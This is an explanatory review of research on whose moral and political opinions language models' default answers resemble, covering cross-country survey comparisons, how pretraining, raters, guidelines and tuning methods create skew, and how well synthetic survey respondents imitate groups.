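Europe is fairly uniform by global standards, so gaps between countries are probably wider worldwide. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) summarises the earlier research. Studies by Durmus and colleagues and by Tao and colleagues found that models' answers often resembled opinion in the United States, other English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. In a 2025 study, models' answers to standard psychological tests fell outside the range found anywhere in the world. In such a case,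 even the country with the highest agreement score differs from the model.

A 2023 study by Atari and colleagues, "Which Humans?", compared ChatGPT with the populations in the World Values Survey. IT Brief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that ChatGPT's answers were closest to those of people in Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. According to *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), the more a country's culture resembled that of the United States, the closer the model was to its people. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Zewail and colleagues, in which GPT models answered a newer version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire more like people in Western countries than like people elsewhere.

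A model's country of origin seems to be a poor guide to whose values it shares. Most of the evidence above comes from American models, but *Made-in China, Thinking in America* finds that American values persist in Chinese models as well. In the European study, DeepSeek's models also answered much as OpenAI's did. An earlier study by Liu and colleagues found collectivist values in two Chinese models and individualist values in two American ones, but its only human comparison was with 30 Chinese university students.

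Daryani and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, newer models from four companies. They used ten World Values Survey indicators on subjects such as national pride, whether certain conduct is justifiable, and whether children should learn obedience. The indicators place each country on a map with two dimensions, the first running from traditional to secular values. The second runs from a concern with physical and economic security to "self-expression", which includes tolerance, gender equality and participation in public life.

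When the researchers asked the models to estimate the answers of a population described only as "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average between 0.49 and 0.62 units away from the 40 countries' actual positions. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so an answer at the centre would have been closer to most countries than the models' answers were. When no country is named, the models' answers evidently don't represent the average country. These aren't quite default answers in the sense used so far, because the prompt asked about other people's opinions and not for the model's own view.

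Naming the country cut the average distance to between 0.15 and 0.24 units, so the models' answers reflected a good deal of the difference between countries. They were least accurate for Thailand, at 0.40 units, and most accurate for Iran, at 0.09. All four models except Gemini placed countries too far towards self-expression. The models' answers were also out of date, matching on average a survey from 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one.

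Older and smaller models did worse on moral questions. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) asked six openly available models to complete the newer Moral Foundations Questionnaire from the viewpoint of 19 countries and cultures. He concludes that the models flatten moral differences between cultures, but his results varied by model. The country named in the prompt made no significant difference to 34 of Mistral 7B's 36 answers, but it significantly affected 34 of the 36 answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, a similarly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

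In Münker's human data, countries differed most on authority, loyalty and purity, three of the foundations that the original theory says divide American conservatives from liberals. A model that gives these concerns little weight would be further from the populations that value them most and from conservatives in its makers' own country, so the same leaning could produce gaps both between and within countries.

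These worldwide comparisons all rely on surveys whose questions may not mean the same thing everywhere. Wightman and colleagues cite Alemán and Woods, who warned in 2016 that the value scales of the World Values Survey are comparable only among advanced post-industrial democracies. Wightman and colleagues also note that models have probably seen the survey's questions and published results many times during training. That exposure might help a model imitate a country on request, but it doesn't explain why the model's default answers would be closer to one country's than another's.

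### American groups beside whole countries

OpinionQA covers groups in one country, and most worldwide studies compare countries without dividing their populations into groups. Wightman and colleagues compare groups and countries on the same scale, but their survey doesn't include the United States. This leaves open whether a model is further from, say, American evangelicals than from the average Pole.

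Akaliyski and colleagues compared people's own values within and between countries. They plotted groups from five large countries on one map, and the groups from each country formed a separate cluster. If that holds for moral questions in the United States, religious and secular Americans would resemble each other more than either resembles most foreign populations. But the analysis concerns broad cultural values, and the clusters might well overlap on a single issue such as abortion, where white evangelicals and atheists differ by 67 points.

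McIntyre (2026) reports that the Toronto company Transformer Lab tested whether leading models share American values and found that, on a range of social and political questions, they were closer to Canadian public opinion than to American opinion. This may be because Canadian opinion as a whole is closer to that of American liberals, whose answers models also tend to resemble. If so, the average American would be further from the models than the average Canadian mainly because of American conservatives, and a gap within the United States would appear as a gap between two countries.

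By a rough calculation with OpinionQA's formula, the gap between Bulgaria and Sweden, Europe's two extremes, would be about 0.11 on a five-point question. Two European countries picked at random would differ by about 0.03. When Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat put the OpinionQA questions to GPT-4.1, its agreement scores with Democrats and Republicans differed by 0.047. By this measure, the American parties are less than half as far apart as Bulgaria and Sweden, but further apart than a typical pair of European countries.

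The figures come from different models and different questions, so they indicate an order of magnitude at most. OpinionQA includes many questions on which the parties barely differ, while the European survey covers subjects on which countries differ for historical reasons. Asking only about abortion, homosexuality and assisted dying would probably widen the gap between the American parties. It might also widen the gaps between countries, since Poland and Sweden disagree about these subjects too.

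## How training produces the skew

To build an assistant, a developer collects text, hires people to write and rate answers, gives them guidelines, generates candidate answers for them to choose between and picks a tuning method. Any of these steps could bring the model's default answers closer to the views of some groups than others. Researchers have run experiments on the candidate answers and the tuning methods, but the evidence about the text, the raters and the guidelines is mostly that the finished models resemble them.

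### The text a model learns from

If the pretraining text caused the skew, base models should already show it. In OpinionQA, they didn't show it by party. When the answer options were shuffled, only OpenAI's larger tuned models leaned towards Democrats. But base models answer survey questions so badly that a lean could go unnoticed. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B) chose the first option for about 95% or more of the questions before any tuning. The researchers concluded that such answers reveal nothing about values.

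The researchers tuned each base model on equal shares of Democratic and Republican answers, then compared the result with the tuned version that the model's maker had released. On 100 questions outside the training data, the makers' versions were between 0.06 and 0.15 away from equal agreement with the two parties, and the evenly tuned versions were between 0.02 and 0.09 away. This suggests that the makers' tuning added a partisan lean, but the figures don't show towards which party. Tuning on equal shares may also have removed a lean that came from the base models' training text. With so few questions, a model with no lean would typically be about 0.04 away from equal agreement by chance.

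Differences between languages suggest that the skew comes partly from the pretraining text. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) examined 21 models' answers to everyday requests in five languages. In English, the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. They leaned less that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards more traditional and security-minded answers. This may be because people who write in Hindi hold different values from people who write in English. But tuning may also have less effect on a model's Hindi answers, because developers tune models mostly on English data.

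### The people who write and rate answers

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people first write example answers for the language model to copy. Other people, called raters, then compare answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices, and the developer tunes the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The moral views of the writers could enter through the examples, and those of the raters through the comparisons.

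Developers publish little about their raters. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the public documents behind OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The companies mostly explained how raters recorded their preferences. They gave much less detail about how they chose and trained the raters, or how the raters' backgrounds might affect the data. They also disclosed less in recent documents than in early ones.

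The published figures on raters are mostly old, like those on OpenAI's young, college-educated raters. Anthropic's 2022 public preference dataset contains 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from only 115 people. Zhang and colleagues note that the dataset isn't balanced by age, gender or ethnicity. With a panel that small, a few prolific raters could noticeably influence what the model learns.

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, describe their raters more fully. They hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling company and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The raters went through training and attention checks. A subset of 2,215 is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education or region. The researchers released the comparisons as a public dataset, so these raters may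 not be the people who rate answers for Meta's assistant.

The raters may explain the models' closeness to young graduates, as Fraser and colleagues said of the workers who labelled Delphi's data, but this explanation is inferred from resemblance. To test it, researchers would have to tune the same model twice, with different groups of people comparing the same answers. The new dataset would allow a small version of that test, because at least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts.

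Raters also often disagree with each other, even when they are trained. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from early work at OpenAI and Anthropic. So it matters how the tuning method handles disagreement, as well as who the raters are.

### What the guidelines ask for

All the developers that Chalkidis examined say in much the same way that models should be helpful, harmless and truthful. In their documents, they often leave it unclear who chose these aims and rarely explain which should come first when the aims conflict.

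None of the three aims mentions religion or politics, but "harmless" is a moral term that people apply differently. Suppose raters must choose the less harmful of two answers about abortion. Some may think mainly of harm to the woman and others of harm to the fetus. If the guidelines don't settle the matter, raters will use their own judgment, and which answer is preferred will depend on who is on the panel.

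The aims may also favour some moral concerns over others. Avoiding harm is close to what moral foundations theory calls care, while loyalty, authority and sanctity have no obvious counterpart among the three aims. This could explain Kirgis's finding that models are more lenient than people about disloyalty, but Kirgis did not test the explanation by changing the guidelines and measuring the result.

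Guidelines probably matter more now than they did in 2022. Chalkidis reports that developers increasingly use feedback from models instead of people. In one such method, which Anthropic calls Constitutional AI, a model produces or compares answers according to written principles. This reduces the direct influence of raters' backgrounds and increases the influence of the principles' wording and of any lean in the model that applies them.

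Chalkidis also argues that current models have a clear Western bias and that developers neglect political and cultural differences. His survey, a working paper covering documents up to GPT-5 in August 2025, can show what companies disclose about their choices but not how those choices affected the models' answers.

### Views that no candidate answer expresses

Raters usually choose between answers that a model has generated, so they cannot vote for a view that is missing from those answers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, a devout rater can only pick the best of them, and that choice provides no training signal about the kind of answer the rater wanted.

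To find out how often this happens, the researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, including requests for travel tips and help with writing, and prepared three answers to each. On 70% of the prompts, the answers differed along one of the two dimensions of the World Values Survey map described in the previous section: traditional versus secular values, or survival (a concern with security) versus self-expression. Two answers were at opposite ends of the dimension, and the third was balanced.

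The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the five countries. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and, for each one, chose a favourite from the three prepared answers and an ordinary answer from the model Llama 3.3. The researchers scored a secular or self-expressive choice as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional or survival one as 0. They left out choices of the Llama answer and averaged each person's remaining scores.

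Preferences varied widely within every country. Most people were near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. But when all 21 models answered in English, their answers were almost always secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored at or above the models' lowest scores on both dimensions.

The study probably overstates how much people differ, because each person saw only about 14 prompts across the two dimensions, or seven on each if they were evenly divided. People who picked at random among the three prepared answers would have scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Each model's score varies less by chance because it averages over all the prompts. But chance can't explain why the models fall to one side of the human average, which was close to "balanced" in every country. A more serious uncertainty is that GPT-4o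 classified the models' answers, and it was right between 80% and 91% of the time on the prepared answers.

The researchers then generated four answers at a time, as developers do when they collect ratings. On average across the models, only 15% of these sets contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival answer. (Elsewhere the paper reports that 60% to 80% of sets lacked such an answer, which fits the second figure but not the first.) Making the models choose their words more randomly didn't reliably help, since the same view can be worded in many ways.

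This limits what better recruitment of raters can achieve. Suppose a developer hires a panel that perfectly mirrors the public and has it rate answers to 1,000 such prompts. A rater who always prefers the traditional answer will see one on about 150 of them. On the other 850, their choice shows only which non-traditional answer they disliked least, and training favors that answer.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues ask one model to write all four answers together, with the instruction that the answers should "represent diverse values". The model can then avoid repeating itself, whereas answers generated separately tend to converge. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither kind of value.

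The researchers tested whether this changes what a model can learn by using GPT-4o to simulate raters who always favoured one kind of value. They took prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, and tuned two Llama models in several ways. When the candidate answers were generated separately, even by 21 different models, the tuned models expressed the favoured value more than the original model in only about half of the comparisons, as expected by chance. With the jointly written answers, they did so in about 70% to 90% of the comparisons.

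This is good experimental evidence that the choice of candidate answers can keep a model from learning a preference. It doesn't show that the method would bring an assistant closer to the views of actual religious or older people. The simulated raters were far more single-minded than real ones, and the same model that chose the answers also judged the outcome, so its mistakes could count as successes.

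### How tuning treats a minority view

Even if every view appears among the candidates, tuning can discard the less popular ones. Reward models usually rest on this formula, where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for two answers:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If 51% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A's reward is only about 0.04 higher. But a model tuned purely to maximize reward will always answer A, because any B would lower its average reward. Xiao and colleagues call this complete loss of the minority preference "preference collapse".

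Developers normally add a penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the model they started from. This prevents pure reward-seeking, but it brings in the starting model's own leanings. When the penalty has a weight of 1, the result for two answers is:

p(A) = s(A) × q(A) / [s(A) × q(A) + s(B) × q(B)]

Here s is the share of each answer in the starting model's output, q is the share of raters who prefer that answer, and p(A) is how often the tuned model gives answer A.

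Suppose the starting model gives a secular answer 90% of the time and a religious one 10% of the time, while 60% of raters prefer the religious answer. With a penalty weight of 1, the tuned model will give the religious answer 0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4), or about 14% of the time, only slightly more often than before tuning. If the developer reduces the weight to 0.1, the figure rises to about 87%, and without a penalty it is 100%. None of these settings reproduces the raters' 60%. The example shows how a skew from the training text could survive tuning even if the raters were perfectly representative.

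The argument is mathematical and assumes that tuning finds the best possible solution, which it rarely does in practice. Xiao and colleagues tested it on two small models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, using a large public set of human preferences. They found the conditions for collapse in pairs of generated answers, where the starting models often gave one answer an almost infinitely higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. However, the imbalance may largely reflect length, since longer answers generally have lower probabilities. The experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it removes moral views in particular.

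The proposed solution replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that in theory the model gives each answer as often as raters prefer it. In its simplest form, this made OPT-1.3B produce unnatural text. A version that applied the new term only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model worked better, reducing the mismatch with the reward model by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT.

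Such a model would match the views of its raters, who may not resemble the public, and its judgment on a moral question would depend partly on chance.

### Training on known mixtures of opinion

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* tests the effect of an uneven mix of opinions directly by controlling how many training answers come from each group. The researchers selected OpinionQA questions on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. There were 200 such questions for Democrats versus Republicans, 156 for people with a college degree versus people with no education beyond high school, and 104 for evangelical Protestants versus everyone else.

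They used half of each set for training, with 25 rewordings of every question, and kept the other half for testing. They then created eleven versions of the training data, raising the first group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

The study compares three tuning methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model copies the given answer. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to make a chosen answer more likely than a rejected one. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), it generates several answers and receives a reward for those that match a target. The three small models were trained along five paths: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. Normally only the last stage used uneven data.

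The study's agreement score isn't the one used in OpinionQA. It counts the test questions on which the model gives each group's most common answer, n₁ for the first group and n₂ for the second:

Agr = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A score of 0.5 means the model sides equally often with both. The amplification score measures how far the model exaggerates the imbalance in its data, where p is the first group's share of the training answers:

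Amp = Agr − p, if p is above 0.5
Amp = p − Agr, if p is below 0.5

Suppose Democrats supply 70% of the answers, and the tuned model's output matches the Democratic answer on 90 questions and the Republican answer on 10. Its agreement score is 0.9 and its amplification is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The maximum possible amplification is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

The next table shows the study's amplification scores, averaged over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight uneven mixtures between 10% and 90%. The highest possible average is 0.25.

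| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 0.13 | −0.09 |

On questions that the training covered, every path exaggerated the imbalance on average, and the choice of path mattered more than the choice of model or groups. Part of the effect comes from counting only the model's most likely answer, because a model that had learned a 70–30 split perfectly would still be counted as choosing the majority answer on every question. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with the full probabilities, and the exaggeration was smaller but didn't disappear. It also persisted when they mixed in five times as many general knowledge questions.

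On questions that the training hadn't covered, the models usually leaned towards the group that supplied more of the data, but by less than that group's share of the data. This lean was weakest for education, perhaps because graduates' answers to one question poorly predict their answers to another.

Amplification largely vanished when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Their agreement with a group then roughly matched its share of the data, so they still leaned toward the groups with larger shares. Many current assistants reason this way, so the results for models that answered directly are less relevant to them.

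One robustness check weakens the claim that the models had learned values. When the researchers listed the options in reverse order, more training answers from a group usually meant less agreement with that group. The models had evidently learned in part to choose particular option numbers, regardless of the content of the options. This casts doubt on the spillover to other questions, since a habit of choosing high or low numbers could produce it without any change in values. The check doesn't undermine the finding that training exaggerates an imbalance between conflicting examples.

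### Removing a lean and passing it on

The researchers also tried to undo a partisan lean with further training. They started with eleven versions of Llama, ranging from complete agreement with Republicans to almost complete agreement with Democrats. A second round of SFT brought all eleven to equal agreement with both parties when between 40% and 60% of the answers in the new data came from Democrats.

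DPO was less effective, leaving models trained on balanced data close to where they had started. The most partisan models needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to reach balance. On the paths with GRPO, some versions couldn't reach balance with any mixture. The path that amplified least, SFT followed by DPO and GRPO, also best preserved an existing lean. On that path, four of the eleven Llama versions, five of the Qwen versions and eight of the OLMo versions never reached equal agreement. A developer who balances the data only at the end may therefore leave much of an earlier lean in place.

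Leans can also pass from one model to another. Companies often train a small "student" model on a larger "teacher" model's answers. In one experiment, pairs of Llama teachers with opposite leans answered 5,000 questions from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, mathematics and common sense. None of the questions asked for an opinion, but students trained on the answers still leaned slightly towards their teacher's group.

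The effect was small. On the questions covered in the teachers' training, the two teachers in a pair differed by an average of 63 percentage points in agreement, while their students differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points. The result is still a reason not to assume that a model's factual answers are free of its opinions, but this kind of transfer probably explains little of the skew in current assistants.

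### From small models to commercial assistants

The researchers changed only the share of answers from each group, and the models' agreement changed with it, which shows that the mix of answers can affect whom a model agrees with. None of the evidence about actual raters is as clear. The experiments also show that the same data can produce different leans under different methods, which may help explain why OpinionQA found a lean towards Democrats in OpenAI's larger tuned models but not in AI21's.

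These results can't show how large the effect is in Claude or GPT. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and learned from 1,300 to 2,500 examples, all multiple-choice survey questions on which the two groups disagreed. A commercial assistant learns from a much wider range of tasks, most of which have nothing to do with those disagreements. Its raters compare written answers for helpfulness and safety, and their views on abortion or religion affect only some of their choices. The study also treats each group as if it had a single opinion, even where the two groups' overall answers were similar.

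Suppose evangelicals supplied 20% of the answers in a dataset that mirrored the public. On divisive questions that the training covered, a model tuned with SFT or DPO would probably side with them less than 20% of the time, at least when it answered without reasoning first. On other divisive questions, it would probably side with them somewhat more often than that. Recruiting representative raters would increase a smaller group's influence where it now has almost none, but it wouldn't guarantee influence in proportion to the group's size.

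## Whether describing the respondent to the model closes the gap

A model whose default answers poorly match a group's views may still be able to reproduce those views on request, just as a political reporter who supports abortion rights may predict fairly well how white evangelicals will answer a poll about abortion. Conversely, a model's default answer might match what most American Catholics think, but the model might still imitate Catholics badly, for example by attributing official church teaching to all of them.

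Members of a group can get answers that suit them better by describing themselves to a model, if the model represents the group's views accurately. Otherwise they may only get a stereotype. To test this, researchers give a model the traits of people who have answered a survey, ask it to answer in their place, and compare these synthetic respondents with the real ones. The synthetic respondents can miss a group's average opinion, exaggerate the differences between groups, or leave out the disagreement within a group.

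In OpinionQA, telling 2023 models which group to imitate brought them closer to most groups but left most of the differences between groups in place. Those prompts described a single trait, and Pew has since tested newer models with much fuller descriptions.

### Pew's digital twins

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports how well synthetic respondents reproduced three American Trends Panel surveys from January, March and April 2026. The researchers created a "digital twin" for each of the 6,700 people compared in the January survey, the 3,398 in March and the 4,981 in April.

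Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) lists what the researchers told the model about each person. The basic profile included age, education, race, gender, party, ideology, income, state and county, attendance at religious services, and how the person voted in 2022 and 2024. The researchers added 71 of the person's answers to a 2025 survey, including answers about how important it is to believe in God to be good and moral, transgender athletes, and cuts to Social Security. They also had GPT-5.1 write observations about each person from the viewpoint of a social scientist, to bring out implications that weren't explicit in the raw data.

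The twins answered one question at a time, with their earlier answers still in the prompt. Each received the same version of the questionnaire as its human counterpart, in the same language and with the options in the same order.

Over nearly 300 questions, the average error was 12 percentage points. On a yes-or-no question, that error would turn a 60–40 split into 72–28 or 48–52. The same average is a larger error on a question with more options, because the differences across all the options can total at most 200 points. The average difference therefore can't exceed 100 points with two options or 50 with four.

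Pew Research Center ran the January survey on two models and found an average error of 11.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 13.3 for GPT-5.1 (*How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model*, 2026). Most of the questions in the three surveys were about politics, but one was about whether abortion should be legal. The last column of the table shows each model's average error over the four answers.

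| | Always legal | Usually legal | Usually illegal | Always illegal | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 23% | 37% | 28% | 11% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13% | 49% | 37% | 0% | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16% | 32% | 49% | 4% | 10.0 |

Among Opus's synthetic respondents, 62% favoured legal abortion, close to the 60% of real Americans who do. Among GPT-5.1's, only a minority did, at 48%. The two models' average errors are nearly the same, so that measure doesn't show whether a poll has the right majority. OpinionQA's formula would also score them about equally, at 0.92 for Opus and 0.91 for GPT-5.1. Opus would score that high even though none of its synthetic respondents wanted a complete ban, which one American in nine supports.

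Both models underestimated support for a ban on abortion and for legal abortion in all cases. Developers train chatbots to avoid views that the developers consider unacceptable, which might explain the first error but does not readily explain the second. Opus chose middle options such as "somewhat" too often throughout the survey, and this general tendency is a better explanation for its errors. GPT-5.1 usually chose middle options too rarely, so its errors on abortion are harder to explain.

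The models did better on some other divisive questions. According to Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026), at least one of them came within five points of the public on how easy it is to get an abortion locally, whether it should be easier, and whether police should be allowed to stop and search anyone who fits the general description of a suspect. However, GPT-5.1 and Opus were most accurate on almost entirely different questions. Pew found no topic on which either model was reliably stronger, so someone who had only the synthetic answers couldn't tell which ones to trust.

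### Errors for Republicans, Black adults and less educated people

Smith reports an average error of 16.1 points for Republicans and 15.1 for Black adults. Chance variation in the human samples explains little of the excess. If Black adults made up a tenth of the smallest survey, their percentages would typically be off by about three points, which would raise an average error of 12 points by less than half a point.

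Part of the error for Republicans comes from changes in their opinions that the models missed. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) compares real and synthetic approval of President Trump:

| | January 2026: real | January 2026: synthetic | April 2026: real | April 2026: synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 72% | 88% | 69% | 88% |
| Democrats | 6% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

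In early 2025, 84% of Republicans approved of Trump, so the synthetic figure was closer to their opinion at that time. Views about abortion or assisted dying usually change more slowly than views about a president, so the 16.1-point figure may exaggerate how badly the models would reproduce Republicans' moral judgments.

The two models described Republicans very differently, which outdated information can't explain. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 65% strongly approved of him. GPT-5.1 put this at 88% and Opus at 46%. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, was popular with 74% of real Republicans and 85% of Opus's synthetic ones, but 63% of GPT-5.1's synthetic Republicans viewed him unfavourably. A shared liberal bias would not produce errors in opposite directions. It seems more likely that neither model had reliable information about the group, and that each fell back on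 its own default tendencies.

For Black adults, one possible explanation is that the models gave party too much weight, even though the profile also included race and attendance at services. Party is a poor guide to Black Protestants' views on homosexuality. However, the 15.1 points come from questions on all topics, and nobody has shown that the weight given to party is the cause.

The synthetic respondents also answered a factual question correctly far more often than real people. In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026), 98% of them correctly answered that the First Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees freedom of the press, compared with 52% of real Americans. With so few wrong answers overall, any group that made up a tenth of the sample must have had at least 80% of its answers right, so the less educated synthetic respondents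 can't have done much worse than the graduates. This happened even though the instructions told the model that it was realistic to be ignorant of some topics. If a model answers factual questions like a graduate when it imitates someone who left school early, it may also express a graduate's opinions, although this question can't show that.

The parties ranked differently in a polling company's test. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes the company's attempt to build the strongest synthetic poll it could. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, and the synthetic answers made groups look more evenly split than they were. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits if synthetic ones fail, but it has no obvious reason to want them to fail more for Democrats. Republicans may therefore be harder to imitate only for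 some models and questions.

### Exaggerated differences between parties

Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that synthetic respondents tend to overstate the differences between demographic groups. In April, the gap between the parties in approval of Trump was 64 points among real respondents and 80 points among synthetic ones.

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, compare this tendency with people's well-known error of overestimating how common a trait is in a group if the trait distinguishes that group from others. Only about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, but because less than 2% of the world's population does, red hair seems typically Irish. The researchers measure how distinctive an answer is by dividing its share among Republicans by its share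 among Democrats.

Their test for exaggeration can be written like this:

predicted(R) = actual(R) + γ × [actual(R) − actual(D)]

Here actual(R) and actual(D) are the average answers of Republicans and Democrats, and predicted(R) is the position that the model attributes to Republicans. If γ is 0, the prediction is accurate. If γ is positive, the model gets the direction of the difference right but exaggerates its size. For example, if Republicans average 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3, a model with a γ of 0.5 would place Republicans at 6.

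Jeoung and colleagues used moral foundations questionnaires from 919 people whose party they knew. They also used ten questions from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, on subjects such as abortion and defence spending. They tested six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Qwen2.5-72B. The models often got the parties' relative positions right but exaggerated them.

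In the election survey, people placed themselves and then each party on a scale, while the models placed only the parties. A party can be more extreme than its supporters, so an accurate answer about the Democratic Party could look like an exaggeration of what Democrats think. Better evidence of exaggeration is that the models' placements were also more extreme than those of people who answered the same question.

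Jeoung and colleagues tried three remedies that help people avoid this error. They warned the model about the error, showed it its first answer and asked for a revision, or asked it for reasons. These prompts reduced the exaggeration but did not remove it.

The study by Smith-Vaniz and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much models exaggerate the difference between liberals and conservatives on moral foundations. On its six-point scale, real conservatives agreed with statements about authority 0.82 points more than real liberals did, and with statements about sanctity 1.05 points more. The models' imitations of the two groups differed by about 1.5 points or more on both, nearly twice the real difference on authority. Most of the exaggeration seems to come from the imitations of liberals, which scored lower on authority than real liberals did.

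### Personas in the self-driving car dilemmas

The Moral Machine is useful for testing whether models exaggerate differences between groups, because conservative and progressive players chose so similarly. Kim and colleagues told GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 that they were, for example, "a conservative person" or "a very religious person", and gave them 10,000 dilemmas. They then measured the distance between opposite personas across the nine preferences, using the same kind of formula as Takemoto.

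The persona's politics changed the models' choices most, whereas real players' choices differed most by age and sex. GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart, and politics also had a strong effect on the other two models. The largest change in GPT-4o concerned social status. Its conservative persona favoured saving people of higher status, while its progressive persona favoured saving people of lower status, reversing the model's default preference. No group of real players reversed any preference.

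The next table gives the distance between each persona and the real players it was supposed to represent, so lower is better. In the top row, the model had no persona and is compared with the average player.

| Persona | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Older | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.28 |
| Younger | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.32 |
| High school education | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.24 |
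| PhD | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| Conservative | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| Progressive | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| Not religious | 0.81 | 0.93 | 1.30 |
| Very religious | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.31 |

Personas helped GPT-3.5 considerably. For 13 of the 14 groups, its choices with a persona were closer to those of the group it was imitating than its default choices were to the average player's. The same was true for only six groups with GPT-4o and seven with Llama 2. GPT-4o's progressive persona was furthest from its group, at 1.16. Progressive players were close to the average player, so GPT-4o would have represented them better without the persona.

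All three models imitated older players (aged 32 and over) better than younger ones. They imitated very religious players slightly worse than non-religious ones, but the difference was negligible for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The results showed no consistent pattern by education or politics.

The players came from all over the world, so this isn't a test of groups within one country. All three models are also old. The prompt included an instruction to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", which is odd for a moral choice. It may have led the models to act out a type of person instead of predicting what such a person would choose.

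### Lost disagreement

Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) found that 47% of the questions had at least one answer option that no synthetic respondent chose. In the human surveys, at least one person chose every option. Two-thirds of the questions had an option chosen by fewer than 1% of synthetic respondents, compared with 1% of the questions in the human surveys. When asked whether the United States or China benefits more from their trade, 98% of synthetic respondents said China, compared with 42% of people. On opinion questions that offered "not sure", synthetic respondents chose it 4% of the time, compared with 16% for people.

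These figures describe the whole sample. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, looked for the same loss within demographic groups. They described Americans to GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 and asked the models what those people would think about unauthorised immigration and abortion. The abortion question came from the 2020 ANES and had four main options, from never permitting abortion to always allowing it as a personal choice. The models severely underrepresented minority opinions within the groups.

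Li and colleagues also tested whether a model that is accurate for broad groups stays accurate for narrower ones, and found substantial inconsistencies. A model might get women's average opinion right, for example, while portraying young women as too permissive and older women as too strict. Similarly, a model that is accurate for Republicans as a whole may still be inaccurate for a 70-year-old Republican who goes to church every week.

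They consider two explanations for the lost disagreement. The training text may overrepresent some opinions, because not everyone has an equal chance to publish theirs. Alternatively, training may reward a model for naming the most common opinion. Suppose a share p of a group holds the majority view, and the model gives that view with probability q. Its chance of matching a randomly chosen member is:

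r = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If 60% of the group calls something wrong, a model that says "wrong" 60% of the time will match 52% of members on average, while a model that always says "wrong" will match 60%. Whenever more than half of the group holds a view, a model matches more members the more often it gives that view, so it matches the most by never expressing the minority view. The title refers to the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose opinions people repeat without reflection.

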